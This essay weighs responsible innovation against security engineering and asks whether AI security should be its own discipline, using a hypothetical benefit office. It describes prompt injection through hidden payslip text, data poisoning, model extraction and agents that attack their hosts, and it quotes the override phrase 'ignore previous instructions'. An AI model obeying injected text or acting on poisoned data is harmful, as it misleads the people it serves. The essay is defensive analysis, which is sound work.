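# Responsible innovation in AI and the case for AI security as a separate engineering discipline

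## What responsible innovation and security engineering are

Responsible innovation is the practice of steering research and technology by anticipating their effects, questioning one's own aims, involving the people a technology will affect, and changing course in response. Security engineering is the practice of designing and running systems so that they keep working as intended when someone deliberately attacks them. The two developed separately, responsible innovation among social scientists and research funders, and security engineering in computer science, banking and the military. AI has brought them together because an AI system can harm people even when nobody attacks it, and is also open to attacks that ordinary software does not face. Protecting an AI system's data, model, tools and infrastructure from deliberate attack is called AI security, and some of the people who do it want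 it to become a separate engineering discipline.

### A benefit office and four failures

A hypothetical housing-benefit office uses an AI assistant. Applicants upload payslips, tenancy agreements and bank statements. The assistant reads them, drafts a decision for a caseworker to approve, and can change the case record itself, for instance by entering a new rent or income figure. Over a year, four things go wrong.

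An applicant uploads a payslip containing a line of white text on a white background. A caseworker cannot see the text, but the AI assistant reads it as an instruction and sets the applicant's recorded income to zero. Security specialists call this prompt injection.

The assistant also wrongly marks one group of applicants' papers as suspicious more often than other people's, though nobody planned this or attacked the system. Perhaps those applicants' employers write payslips by hand, and the supplier trained the model on very few handwritten payslips.

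Meanwhile, the office has become worried about forged applications and introduces an identity check that accepts only a passport or a driving licence. The check reduces forgeries, but it also reduces genuine claims from people who have neither document.

Then a thief copies the model from the supplier's servers. The theft changes no case records, but the thief can now run the model in private and test forged documents on it until one passes.

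The office is imaginary, but the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which oversees the country's benefits, had a similar problem with wrongful flagging when it used an algorithm to pick out housing-benefit claims for review. The Guardian, in *DWP algorithm wrongly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024), reported that more than 200,000 people had wrongly faced investigation and that two-thirds of the claims marked as high risk were legitimate. According to the campaign group Big Brother Watch, in *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024), the department had defended the rollout with a pilot in which two-thirds of high-risk cases were receiving the wrong amount. Over three years of use, only about a third were, and the group put the cost of the unnecessary checks at about £4.4m. These figures cover all claimants together,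 so they are evidence of wrongful flagging on a large scale, but not that any one group fared worse than another.

In November 2026, IBTimes UK reported that the Department for Work and Pensions was testing an AI model to choose which claims for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, to review (*DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, 2026). Staff would make all the decisions. The concerns were about bias, transparency and the stress on claimants.

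### Responsible innovation

Responsible innovation starts when someone decides to build or buy the assistant, before a manager has any of the office's failures to repair.

*Developing a framework for responsible innovation* (Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten, 2013) sets out the version of responsible innovation that UK research funders adopted. It defines responsible innovation as taking care of the future through shared stewardship of science and innovation in the present. Funders, universities, companies and the public must share this duty because no single scientist or firm controls what becomes of a technology. They must act in the present because of a problem David Collingridge described in 1980. People can still change a technology while it is new, but by the time they know what it will do, money and habit have made it hard to change.

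The framework has four dimensions. Anticipation means asking "what if" questions early and systematically, without claiming to forecast. Reflexivity means that researchers and their institutions examine their own assumptions and motives, and accept that other people may see the problem differently. Inclusion means involving people who are not experts while their views can still make a difference. Responsiveness is the capacity to change direction when the answers call for it, and without it the other three change nothing. In the benefit office, anticipation might have raised the question of what happens to an applicant with no passport. Inclusion would have meant asking a local advice centre, whose staff could probably have answered quickly. Responsiveness would have meant adding a second way to prove identity before the check went live.

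Stilgoe and his co-authors also sort questions about a new technology into questions about products, processes and purposes. Product questions are about the technology and its effects, such as who benefits from the assistant, who bears the risks and what remains unknown. Process questions are about how the work is done, including who sets the standards, who takes part and who answers for it if things go wrong. Purpose questions are about why the work is being done and what the alternatives are. Governments have long experience with product questions, which make up most of risk assessment and regulation, but much less with purpose questions. For the office, a purpose question would be whether it wants the assistant in order to pay people sooner or to employ fewer caseworkers, since a team would build a different system for each aim.

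The framework took shape partly through a British geoengineering project called SPICE (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering), which studied whether particles high in the atmosphere could cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. The project included an outdoor test in which a balloon one kilometre up would hold a hose that sprayed a little water. The test itself was close to harmless, but the research councils that funded it made it conditional on a review by an independent panel, which used five criteria. Two were conventional: safety and compliance with regulations. The other three were whether the team had explained the project's purpose clearly, whether it had described possible applications and impacts and a way to keep them under review, and whether it had a way to learn what the public and other interested groups thought. The panel wanted more work on these three,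 and the councils postponed the test in 2011. The team cancelled it the following year, citing the lack of rules for such experiments and a patent application that raised a conflict of interest.

SPICE shows that questions about a project's purpose can stop it even when it meets safety requirements. It is weaker evidence that the framework leads to better decisions, because Stilgoe and colleagues developed their ideas while working with the project, and nobody knows what would have happened if the balloon had been launched.

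The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) restated the four dimensions as verbs for the researchers it funds: anticipate, reflect, engage and act. Researchers anticipate by describing and analysing possible impacts, intended or not, to explore them rather than predict them. They reflect on their purposes and motivations and on the uncertainties and assumptions in the work. They engage by opening all this to wider debate, and they act by using the results of this process to influence the direction of the research. EPSRC treats risk and regulation as only part of the process. It also acknowledges that some of the necessary skills will be unfamiliar to engineers and physical scientists, and suggests that they work with social scientists, ethicists and specialists in public engagement.

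*What is RRI?*, ORBIT's introduction to "responsible research and innovation", as funders usually call it, lists "Is this research required at all?" among the questions for the reflecting step. ORBIT, which trains researchers in the subject, advises them to reflect in groups, because most people find it hard to see their own preconceptions. It also offers a version for computing research, AREA 4P, in which researchers work through the four verbs for the process, the product, the purpose and the people involved. Its reasons for a separate version include the speed at which computing spreads and the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a system that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. The benefit office has the same problem, because the supplier trained the model, a contractor connected it to the case records, a manager approved the purchase and a caseworker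 clicked "accept".

ORBIT describes the approach as something EPSRC mandates, but EPSRC's own wording is softer. EPSRC says it does not want to be prescriptive. It recommends that all researchers show awareness of the principles, and says detailed consideration may be premature in some areas and required in others. EPSRC's wording is the better guide because EPSRC is the funder, while ORBIT sells the training.

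The looseness is partly deliberate. Weerawardhana, Walker and Patel, in *Why Responsible Research and Innovation matters in AI research*, argue that a single ethics approval at the start of an AI project is not enough and that researchers have to keep returning to these questions as the work goes on. They offer no definitive how-to guide because, they say, a fixed procedure would decay into box-ticking. That is a reasonable fear, but if every project devises its own methods and goals, an outsider will struggle to tell a serious effort from a token one. Security work is easier to judge in at least one respect, because engineers can often break a protection to show that it fails.

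### Security engineering

All engineers plan for error and accident, but security engineers also plan for malice. Unlike wind acting on a bridge, an attacker looks for the weakest point. Suppose an AI assistant misreads one document in a million. That is an excellent record for most purposes, but an attacker who finds that document can submit it repeatedly. A failure rate measured on ordinary cases is therefore weak evidence of how the system will perform when an attacker chooses the cases.

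The work usually begins with assets, the things worth protecting. In the office these include the case records, the applicants' personal data, the benefit money, the model and the service itself. Adversaries are the people who might attack the assets, such as an applicant seeking money they are not due, an organised fraud ring, a caseworker who takes bribes, or a competitor of the supplier. They differ in skill, access and patience, so a measure that stops one may not slow another. A security policy is a short statement of what must and must not happen, for example that no income figure changes without a caseworker's approval. A threat model is a written account of what needs protecting, who might attack it, how they might do so, and what the consequences would be.

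It makes sense to choose security controls only after that. These are the technical or organisational measures that prevent, detect or limit an attack. To counter the hidden text in the payslip, the office could strip invisible text from uploads, remove the assistant's permission to edit records, or log every edit so that a supervisor can reverse it. None of these is perfect, and somebody has to accept or refuse the risk that remains, called the residual risk.

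Controls can work exactly as planned and still leave people unprotected if the policy behind them is wrong. The hijackers of 11 September 2001 got knives past airport screeners because the rules of the time allowed short blades. Controls can also seem sound in design but fail in use, so security engineers want good reason to rely on each one, which they call assurance. They also look at incentives. If the office judges its caseworkers by the number of cases they close, they will soon approve each change of income without much thought.

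Whether a system counts as secure also depends on what people include in it. A supplier usually means only the product, but the office using it must also include the network, the caseworkers and the applicants. A model that a supplier has honestly certified as secure can therefore still fail badly once an office connects it to live records.

Security engineers commonly protect three properties. Confidentiality means that only authorized people can see or copy something, and the theft of the model breaches it. Integrity means that information changes only in ways the policy allows, and the zero in the income field breaches it. Availability means that authorized people can use a system when they need to.

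A cyber-attack forced the DWP's systems offline in late 2026, a large example of lost availability. Bureau of AI reported in *UK DWP hack that locked benefits claimants out of online services* (2026) that people on Universal Credit, pensions and disability benefits had no online access for a fourth day running, and that 600 civil servants had moved over to staff the phone lines. The department said regular payments went out as normal, though some claimants reported late or missing money. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs there was no evidence at that point that anyone had taken personal data, so the attack appeared not to have breached confidentiality.

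The government also blamed "AI-enabled" attackers, but KBY Technologies pointed out in *DWP and Canada AI-Enabled Cyber Attacks* (2026) that it had not shown how AI was involved. Even if the government is right, this was not a matter for AI security in the sense above, which concerns attacks on AI systems, whatever tools the attacker uses.

With both vocabularies in hand, the four failures look like this:

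| Failure | Is there an attacker? | What a security engineer would ask | What someone practising responsible innovation would ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered record | Yes, the applicant | Why can text in an upload change a record? | Does the office need an assistant that can edit records? |
| Wrongful flagging | Not as far as anyone knows | Could someone have tampered with the training data? | Who pays for the errors, and has anyone spoken to them? |
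| Identity check | Yes, the forger, but the harm falls on other people | Does the check stop forgeries? | How will people without these documents claim? |
| Stolen model | Yes, the thief | Who could reach the supplier's servers? | Whose data went into the model, and who will tell them? |

The identity check is a difficult case because it works as a security control but also keeps some people from a service they are entitled to. The office could describe this as a loss of availability, but only if its security policy includes those applicants among the people whose access matters. No step in security engineering guarantees that anyone will think of them. Responsible innovation requires inclusion, so it is much more likely to bring them to the office's attention, but it has no method of its own for testing whether the check or the gentler alternative stops forgeries.

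### Discipline, profession and function

People who ask whether AI security should be "separate" may mean a separate discipline, profession or function. A discipline is a body of problems, knowledge and methods that people can teach. A profession is an occupation with its own entry requirements, standards and duties. A function is a unit or post inside an organisation that is responsible for a kind of work. Evidence that AI security should be separate in one of these senses does not necessarily support separating it in the others.

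The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) offer a useful test of disciplinary knowledge in *What Is AI Safety?*, a paper on a neighbouring field. They examine the claim that AI safety is a branch of safety engineering, which identifies hazards in engineered systems and reduces the risk from them. They argue that the claim has content only if it means that safety engineering has distinctive methods and that work counts as AI safety to the extent that it applies those methods to AI. If the claim meant only that both fields try to prevent harm, the reference to engineering would add nothing.

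The same reasoning applies to AI security. Its practitioners share an aim and an object, since they all want to protect AI systems, but that is not enough to make it a discipline. Bank security staff all want to protect banks, and few people conclude that bank security is a discipline. AI security is a separate discipline only if it has methods that a competent security engineer does not already have and could not routinely pick up. Harding and Kirk-Giannini use "discipline" more broadly, for any recognisably cohesive community of researchers inquiring into a subject. Nearly any busy research topic meets that standard, so it does little to settle this dispute.

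This section borrows their test, although they would define AI safety by its aim of preventing or reducing harm from AI systems, rather than by its methods. They argue that a boundary based on method would exclude philosophical and policy work that also reduces harm. Boundaries matter to them because they affect what researchers read, whom they work with, and whom politicians treat as experts. The same concern applies to AI security. Strict methodological boundaries might make the discipline more rigorous but exclude colleagues with other relevant knowledge, such as who has no passport.

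Harding and Kirk-Giannini also conclude that AI companies should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. They infer this from the structure of the research field, and the inference needs more support than they give it. Two teams can draw on the same body of knowledge but stay separate so that one can check the other, and a single team can include people from several disciplines, as most hospital wards do.

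The classic account of occupations is *The System of Professions* (1988), by the sociologist Andrew Abbott. He argues that professions compete for jurisdiction, or recognised control over a kind of problem. Social or technical change can weaken a profession's control over its work or create new work, as the spread of computers did, and rival groups then move in. One group may take over another's work, as psychotherapists did from the clergy, or the groups may divide it, as lawyers and accountants did. Professions compete using abstract knowledge, which their members can apply to problems they have not met before. Other occupations compete too, but by Abbott's definition only a profession can use such knowledge "to annex new areas" and claim them as its own work.

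On this reading, the call for a separate AI security discipline is partly a bid for professional territory. Security staff, machine-learning engineers and the people running corporate "responsible AI" programmes, which aim to make AI systems fair, transparent and accountable, could each claim the hidden text in the payslip as their problem. The claim about knowledge behind the bid may still be true, but testimony from people who would gain from the new title or sell certificates for it needs closer scrutiny.

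In Abbott's history of librarianship, cataloguing was an esoteric skill until librarians codified it, and the work then passed down to clerical staff. Something similar could happen to AI security, whoever wins control of it, if it turned out to be mostly a checklist. Abbott's theory is better at explaining past contests between professions than at predicting who will win new ones. One reviewer of *The System of Professions*, writing in 2019, points out that Abbott gives no way to weigh the many forces he describes, so a reader can see where a contest will start but not how it will end.

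Organisations may set up functions for more practical reasons, such as a legal requirement, a customer asking whom to ring, or a job that is everyone's responsibility but is not getting done. The benefit office could appoint a head of AI security without anyone having shown that the knowledge is new, or it could accept that the knowledge is new and send two of its existing security staff on a course. A title means little unless its holder has a decision right, the recognised authority to approve, refuse or stop something, such as giving the assistant write access to case records.

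The answers can differ widely within a single field. Privacy, for example, has a substantial body of law and technique to teach, and European data protection law requires public authorities to appoint a data protection officer, but people can mostly practise it without a licence.

### Four positions

Advocates of a separate discipline argue that attackers can exploit what an AI system has learned as well as mistakes in its code, so defending it requires its own knowledge, methods and training. Others would keep AI security within ordinary security work, since an AI system is still software on a network and existing teams can learn whatever is new about it. A third group wants to combine security with ethical and social work, because the same design decisions, like the one that let the assistant edit records, can allow both attacks and harm that involves no attacker. Critics of all three positions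 fear that people will treat security as a substitute for safety and ethics, so that an office with a well-defended assistant stops asking whether the assistant treats people fairly.

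## The case for a discipline of its own

Microsoft made an early version of the case in *Securing the Future of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning at Microsoft*, a paper it announced on 7 February 2019 about what it called "net-new security engineering challenges". Machine learning, the method behind most current AI, derives a program's behaviour from examples instead of rules written by a programmer. Microsoft wrote the paper for heads of security engineering across the industry and told them that AI would change familiar parts of their work, such as authentication, which establishes who a user is, and input validation, which checks what a user sends. The paper covered only security problems unique to AI, but Microsoft expected its findings to overlap somewhat with privacy and ethics. On the paper's download page, Microsoft (2024) still describes it as "early thinking".

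In *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (November 2019), Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues from Microsoft and Harvard listed 11 kinds of attack alongside six kinds of failure that need no attacker, such as a system meeting conditions that nobody tested it for. They had noticed that software developers and lawyers tended to mistake machine-learning failures for familiar attacks such as data theft. They stressed that in seven of the 11 attacks, the attacker breaks no technical rule about access. For example, researchers copied a credit-risk model within ten minutes by sending it 1,150 queries and recording the answers. A security team would know how to investigate the thief in the benefit-office example, who broke into a server, but it could mistake copying by query for heavy use by an ordinary customer.

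Microsoft's working documents soon separated malicious failures from unintended ones again. The guide Microsoft staff use to rank the severity of AI flaws covers only the malicious ones. *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019) includes an attack that reveals whether a particular person's record was in the training data, but classes it as "a privacy issue, not a security issue" and leaves the response to privacy staff. Other documents still covered both kinds of failure. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) cites the Microsoft and Harvard list for its attacks and also discusses unintended failures, and Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) again treats safety and security together.

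These documents and later ones support an argument for a separate discipline, which goes roughly like this:

1. An AI system learns its behaviour from data, so an attacker can corrupt the behaviour by corrupting the data.
2. A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on in one stream of text, and cannot reliably keep them apart.
3. Engineers often cannot patch a flaw in a model as they would patch a line of code.
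4. AI agents, which carry out tasks by operating other software, have real permissions, so an attack on one can change records, move money or delete files.
5. Existing security methods therefore leave a gap that needs its own specialists.

### What an attacker can aim at

McGraw, Bonett and colleagues (2019), in *Security Engineering for Machine Learning*, offer a simple map of the attacks. An attacker either manipulates a system, to change how it behaves, or extracts something secret from it. Either kind of attack can target the input, the training data or the model itself, which makes six categories. In the benefit office they might look like this:

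| Target | Manipulation | Extraction |
|---|---|---|
| Input | An applicant hides text in a payslip to change the assistant's output | Someone who sees only the assistant's output works out what an applicant submitted |
| Training data | A fraud ring gets fake payslips into the data for the next version | Someone queries the model until it reveals details of past applicants |
| Model | The supplier builds on a free model in which a stranger has hidden a harmful behaviour | A competitor reconstructs the model from its answers |

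When McGraw and his co-authors wrote, most of the research was about manipulated inputs, and they found few examples of manipulated models. They still thought the danger deserved attention, because developers often build on models that others have published.

### Poisoned training data

A model contains a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that determine its output. During training, software compares the model's output for each of a great many examples with the right answer and adjusts the parameters slightly to bring the two closer. The model's ability to recognise a forged payslip comes from these accumulated adjustments, not from a rule that someone wrote. An attacker can therefore control some of the adjustments by supplying some of the examples, which security specialists call data poisoning.

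Suppose the benefit office's supplier retrains its forgery detector every month on claims that caseworkers have approved. A fraud ring designs a fake payslip and uses it in forty small, unremarkable claims, which busy caseworkers approve. The forty payslips enter the training data as genuine. After the next retraining, the detector rates that design as safe, and the ring starts using it for large claims. No one has broken into the supplier's systems. Microsoft's 2019 announcement made the same point, that attackers do not need to break into a dataset if they can contribute to it, and that enough malicious data in the right format will eventually pass as trusted data.

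Siva Kumar and colleagues cite an experiment on a model that recommended doses of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Researchers made 8% of the training data malicious, which changed the dose by about 75% for half of the patients. The experiment shows that the damage can be much larger than the share of bad data, but the figure is a poor guide to the current danger because the model was far simpler than the ones behind today's assistants and few attackers could control 8% of a very large dataset. A public case was Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Tay learned partly from its conversations, so hostile users needed only Twitter accounts to teach it to produce bigoted replies.

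Poisoning is hard to spot because malicious data can look merely unusual. Marshall and his colleagues called it the greatest security threat in machine learning at the time, since engineers had no standard way to detect it and relied heavily on unchecked public data. They advised engineers to record where each piece of data came from, so they could later remove the bad examples and retrain the model, or go back to an earlier version. Ordinary security still matters. In one of their examples, an attacker poisons a company's model by breaking into the well-known website that supplies its training data on oil prices. A conventional security engineer could have prevented that break-in, but would probably need help to work out what the bad prices had done to the model.

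### Instructions and data in one stream

The white text in the benefit office's payslip worked because of how language models process text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains the problem by comparing it with an older attack on databases. He wrote it because he kept meeting experienced security professionals who assumed the two attacks were alike.

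Programs use the language SQL to give commands to databases. Suppose a web page asks for a surname, and the program behind it pastes whatever the visitor types into the command "find the record for this surname". An attacker could use SQL injection to delete every record by typing a surname, then a character that ends the command, and then a second command that deletes the records. The database receives all this as one piece of text and carries out both commands.

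Programmers prevent SQL injection with a parameterised query. The program sends the database a command with a marked gap, and sends the visitor's text, such as a surname, separately to fill it. The database has already parsed the command by then, so it can only treat the text as a value to look up, even if the text reads like an order to delete everything. The fix works for any input, including attacks nobody has thought of yet.

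Language models have no equivalent. The benefit office's software joins its own instruction, perhaps "extract the monthly income", to the text of the payslip. It then splits the result into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model predicts the most likely next token, adds it to the sequence and repeats this until the answer is complete. The office's instruction and the applicant's payslip are both tokens in that sequence. Training makes the model likely to follow the office's instruction, but a sentence in the payslip can also influence the prediction.

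Developers can make the attack harder by training models to give priority to the developer's instructions, marking the payslip as data, or trying to detect suspicious text. David C warns particularly against relying on lists of forbidden phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", because an attacker can always reword the attack. He sees all these measures as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that lacks it, and he thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection. His claim is about current language models, and a different design might one day make that distinction. It is still a good reason to think that a standard security remedy does not work for the models organisations are buying now.

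### Flaws without a line to correct

When a tester finds that a web form accepts a malicious command, a programmer can usually find the faulty line of code, change it and check that the form now rejects the command. A model has no such line to change, because a tendency to obey hidden text is spread across parameters that also help the assistant read ordinary payslips. The supplier can train the model further on examples of hidden text, but must then test whether the improvement extends to text hidden in other ways and whether the model has become worse at anything else.

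Testing is also harder than it sounds. Developers usually set aside part of their data before training and test the finished model on it. McGraw and colleagues point out that a good result doesn't guarantee that the model will work on different kinds of data, which an attacker is free to choose. They prefer to change how the model represents its input internally, so that it discards details irrelevant to the task. For example, a little visual noise should not make an image-recognition system mistake a turtle for a rifle. McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues (2020) followed this with a fuller study of design risks, *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems*.

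They also say that these ideas are not new, since statisticians and specialists in numerical computing have long studied how small errors and odd data points can distort a result. That helps the case for a separate discipline in one way, because few security engineers learn such material. But it also means that other fields already teach and study much of it.

The premise is weaker for complete AI systems than for models, since most of the software around a model is ordinary code. The benefit office could use a small program to strip invisible text from uploads without changing the model. Existing public catalogues can also cover many of the new flaws. Security teams use one catalogue for specific flaws in specific products and another, the Common Weakness Enumeration, for general types of weakness. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021) treats the attacks on the Microsoft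 and Harvard list as candidates for the Common Weakness Enumeration. An entry there would let security teams record and discuss a flaw using a system they already know, though it would not fix the flaw.

### Agents with permissions

An assistant that only drafts text can mislead a caseworker, who may still notice the mistake. An agent can also act, because the software around the model carries out some of the model's output. For example, the model might produce a request to set the income on a case to zero. The software recognises the request and sends it to the case-record system, which accepts it because the office has given the assistant permission to edit records.

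In a similar weakness, which security engineers call the "confused deputy", someone without permission to do something gets a permitted program to do it for them. Engineers can normally fix a confused deputy, but David C argues that a language model is "inherently confusable" and that designers should plan for it to fail. They should assume that an attacker who can inject text can use any tool the model can use. He recommends a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from someone, its permissions should drop to that person's level. While reading a payslip, the benefit office's assistant could then do only what the applicant could do, so it could not edit the record.

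This rule would have prevented the altered record, whatever the hidden text contained. It would also make the assistant less useful, because the office bought it partly to read documents and update records without a caseworker retyping the figures. David C accepts that some risk will remain and says a language model may be the wrong choice where an organisation cannot tolerate that risk.

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes that security frameworks often assume either many users with few permissions or a few trusted people with many. An organisation that runs thousands of agents may instead have many users with many permissions, all working faster than its staff can check. The paper also calls for security teams to prepare for an agent that attacks the computers it runs on, whether or not an attacker directs it.

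### Whether the gap needs its own specialists

The first four premises make a good case that ordinary security methods, applied without change, will miss some attacks on AI systems and fail to fix others. To conclude that a separate discipline should fill this gap, the argument also needs the premise that competent security engineers can neither routinely learn what is missing nor get it by working with colleagues who know machine learning.

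McGraw and colleagues come closest to making the case for a separate discipline. In their view, most early security work tried to protect machine-learning systems that had already been built. They want engineers to consider attacks while choosing the data, the learning method and the input representation. Making those choices well requires knowledge of both attackers and machine learning. But McGraw and colleagues do not show that one person must have both, or that a machine-learning engineer with some security training could not do the work.

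Marshall and colleagues drew a different conclusion from the same gap. They observed that the skills of security engineers and data scientists rarely overlap, and wrote their guide so that the two could discuss new threats without learning each other's jobs. They give each attack a parallel from traditional security, comparing targeted data poisoning, for example, with malicious software that stays hidden on a network. The parallels help a security engineer judge how serious an attack is, but are less help in stopping it, because many of the guide's defences come from machine-learning research and use mathematics that a typical security engineer would not know.

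David C's evidence both supports and weakens the case for a separate discipline. If many experienced professionals misunderstand prompt injection, their training has a dangerous gap, because someone who expects a complete fix may give the model too many permissions while waiting for it. But he corrects the mistake in a short article, and his main remedies are limited permissions, safeguards outside the model, and monitoring, all of which security engineers already understand. He adds that many courses for developers who build AI systems now cover prompt injection. A good security engineer could probably learn this fairly quickly.

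The conclusion that AI security should be a separate discipline does not follow from the four premises, though it may still be true. The case for specialists is strongest for work inside the model, such as finding poisoned data or making a model resist manipulated inputs, and weakest for limiting what an agent may do. Tests of defences and studies of people doing the work are better evidence of whether specialists are needed than further argument from the mechanisms.

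Rapid change also makes it difficult to found a discipline. The 2019 work dealt mostly with classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories. Prompt injection got its name only in 2022, and agents have since become a central concern. A course built around the 2019 attacks would have needed substantial revision within a few years. A discipline would need principles that still apply as attacks change, which is the kind of abstract knowledge Abbott expects of a profession.

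### A broad agenda for the field

*AI Security Priorities* covers much more than these mechanisms. Its authors come from Irregular (a company that tests the security of AI models), the research institute RAND, and several other companies and institutes. They define AI security as the challenges, capabilities and practices that arise where cybersecurity and AI meet. This includes protecting a model's parameters from theft, testing whether models make cyber-attacks easier, using AI to defend networks, and containing AI agents that might turn malicious.

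The agenda concludes that AI security "is not simply an extension of traditional cybersecurity or software assurance", partly because it now includes strategy, policy, institutions and governance as well as engineering. It also recommends building on existing security practice and developing new capabilities only where risks specific to AI make them necessary. The two positions are compatible if AI security is a field in the sense of an area where many kinds of expert need to coordinate. But a field that covers everything from tamper-proof hardware to national deterrence is unlikely to be a single engineering discipline, because hardly anyone could master its methods. None of the agenda's 18 priority areas is the creation of a separate profession, and it recommends that machine-learning and security experts collaborate on research into agents that attack their hosts.

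The priorities came from more than 20 experts. Researchers from Irregular and RAND first interviewed five people, out of 30 they had invited, and drew up a list of 60 possible projects. Fourteen people then attended a workshop, seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society. They added projects and scored them for importance. Seven more experts estimated how much effort each project would take, and the researchers counted the existing efforts on each. They then calculated:

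cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The added one stands for the new project, which would share the benefit with the existing ones.

A US strategy to deter other countries from stealing or sabotaging AI systems ranked first in importance, followed by sharing information about threats and incidents, and then by rules for what AI agents may do. A public hub for security guidance and training materials ranked first in cost-effectiveness, followed by specifications for expert red-teaming (in which testers act as attackers) and plans for responding to incidents.

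The order at the top of the importance list means very little, because less than one point separates the first three projects, which scored 46.89, 46.75 and 46.00. The researchers converted the experts' scores from a scale of 1 to 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, to match the descriptions the experts had used. If one of the 14 experts had given a project 5 instead of 4, its average would have risen by more than six points. Larger differences may be more reliable, such as the gap between these three projects and the hub, which scored only 8.75.

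Effects on society appear mainly in one priority, "implications analysis", which ranks eighth for cost-effectiveness. The proposed work is about cyber-attacks, although the name suggests a broader study of how AI affects people. Analysts would trace how AI-assisted hacking techniques might lead to economic, political and social harm. One of the authors' examples is WannaCry, the 2017 ransomware attack that reached Britain's National Health Service. The work would not cover harm that involves no attacker, such as an AI system wrongly flagging a benefit claimant. Elsewhere, the authors suggest that organisations using agents should involve stakeholders in deciding what level of risk is acceptable. That is closer to responsible innovation, but it is a small part of the agenda. This may be partly because the workshop's organisers chose participants for their experience in AI development, cybersecurity,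 AI policy and national security.

Some of the authors also disclose that they could profit from the recommendations. Three work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming, evaluation and auditing, and two of them co-founded the company and own shares in it. The agenda calls for specifications or standards in these areas, which could enlarge Irregular's market. Irregular's researchers also helped design the interviews and the workshop. Another author co-founded Watertight AI, a start-up that makes tools for monitoring AI agents, and the recommendations on agents closely fit its products.

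RAND arranged an independent review to offset these interests. The reviewers had no financial stake in organisations that the recommendations could affect, and they read the full disclosure first. RAND asked them whether the method could systematically favour the authors with conflicts, and whether the evidence supported the recommendations. The review is a serious safeguard, and the project ranked most important, national deterrence, is not an obvious product for either company. But reviewers can only assess the experts' answers, and cannot add the views of people who were not invited. The authors acknowledge that recruiting through professional networks may have biased the sample. The agenda is good evidence of what a group of well-placed specialists wants, but weaker evidence that the field needs more specialists.

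### Rules written for AI alone

Governments and standards bodies have begun to write separate security rules for AI. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) sets out 13 voluntary principles that cover an AI system from design to disposal. The government justified a separate code by citing data poisoning, indirect prompt injection, the difficulty of seeing how models work, and differences in how organisations manage data. In its consultation, 80% of respondents endorsed the plan.

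Several provisions closely match the argument for a separate discipline. Developers must document where public training data came from, because they will probably discover any poisoning only after training, if at all. An AI system should have only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function. Developers must have plans for when they cannot provide an update. The Code also warns that a higher risk will remain in AI systems even after organisations apply security controls. Much of the rest would be familiar to any security team, including keeping an inventory of assets, controlling access, logging activity and preparing for incidents.

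The UK government submitted the Code to the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), which used it as the basis for a technical specification and then for a European standard, EN 304 223. ETSI (2026) called AI "a distinct cybersecurity challenge" when it announced the standard in January 2026, and said the standard combined established practice with new measures for AI.

Both bodies nevertheless place AI security inside an existing field. The UK government calls it a subset of cyber security and tells readers to treat the Code as an addendum to its code for ordinary software. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2026), the text of the standard, also uses "subset". Separate rules do not require a separate discipline. Hospitals, for example, can have their own fire-safety rules and still employ ordinary fire engineers. Under the Code, organisations should add AI to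 their existing cyber security training for staff and use independent security testers with technical skills relevant to the AI systems they test.

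## The case for keeping AI security inside ordinary security work

An AI system is software that runs on ordinary computers, and attackers can often reach it through weaknesses that security teams have known about for decades. Some specialists therefore want existing security teams to handle AI security. They add that a separate team would repeat an old mistake, because outside specialists tend to arrive after designers have made the important choices.

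Lai and Spring make this case in *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, written for the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). A product is "secure by design" if its manufacturer treats customers' security as a core business requirement from the first idea to the end of the product's life, and if the product is secure to use as delivered. Lai and Spring think AI developers have skipped too many ordinary practices, and name several to start with.

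Developers can take several security measures without knowing much about how a model learns. They should give publicly known flaws a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, so that suppliers and customers know they are discussing the same flaw. They should list the components of each product in a "software bill of materials" that includes the model and the data it depends on. If someone found that a public dataset contained poisoned examples, the benefit office could then check whether its supplier had used it. Software that loads models should be written in memory-safe languages, which stop a program from reading or overwriting memory by mistake. It should also guard against hostile model files, because some file formats can carry code that runs when a developer opens the file.

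Lai and Spring accept that some problems specific to AI would remain, such as an altered image that hides an object from a security camera. They consider such attacks similar in concept to known weaknesses but different in practice. They also argue that these problems matter mainly once the rest of the system is secure, because until then an attacker can change a model's output by breaking into the computer it runs on. Someone with a caseworker's stolen password, for instance, could set an income to zero without using hidden text.

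This is a good argument about what to fix first in a badly protected system, but it is less convincing about attackers who have no way into the computer. The applicant with the altered payslip has no password and perhaps no hacking skill, so the attack specific to AI is easier for them than breaking in. They can type white text on a white background in a minute.

### Adding AI to an existing programme

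The OWASP AI Exchange has turned the idea into a method. OWASP is a non-profit organisation that publishes free guidance on software security, and more than 170 people have written for the Exchange. The Exchange's *AI Security Overview* divides AI security into threats to assets specific to AI, such as training data, and threats to everything else. An organisation's existing security programme already deals with the second group, so the Exchange concentrates on the first. Its *General controls* assigns the AI-specific threats to the existing programme as well, rather than to a separate one.

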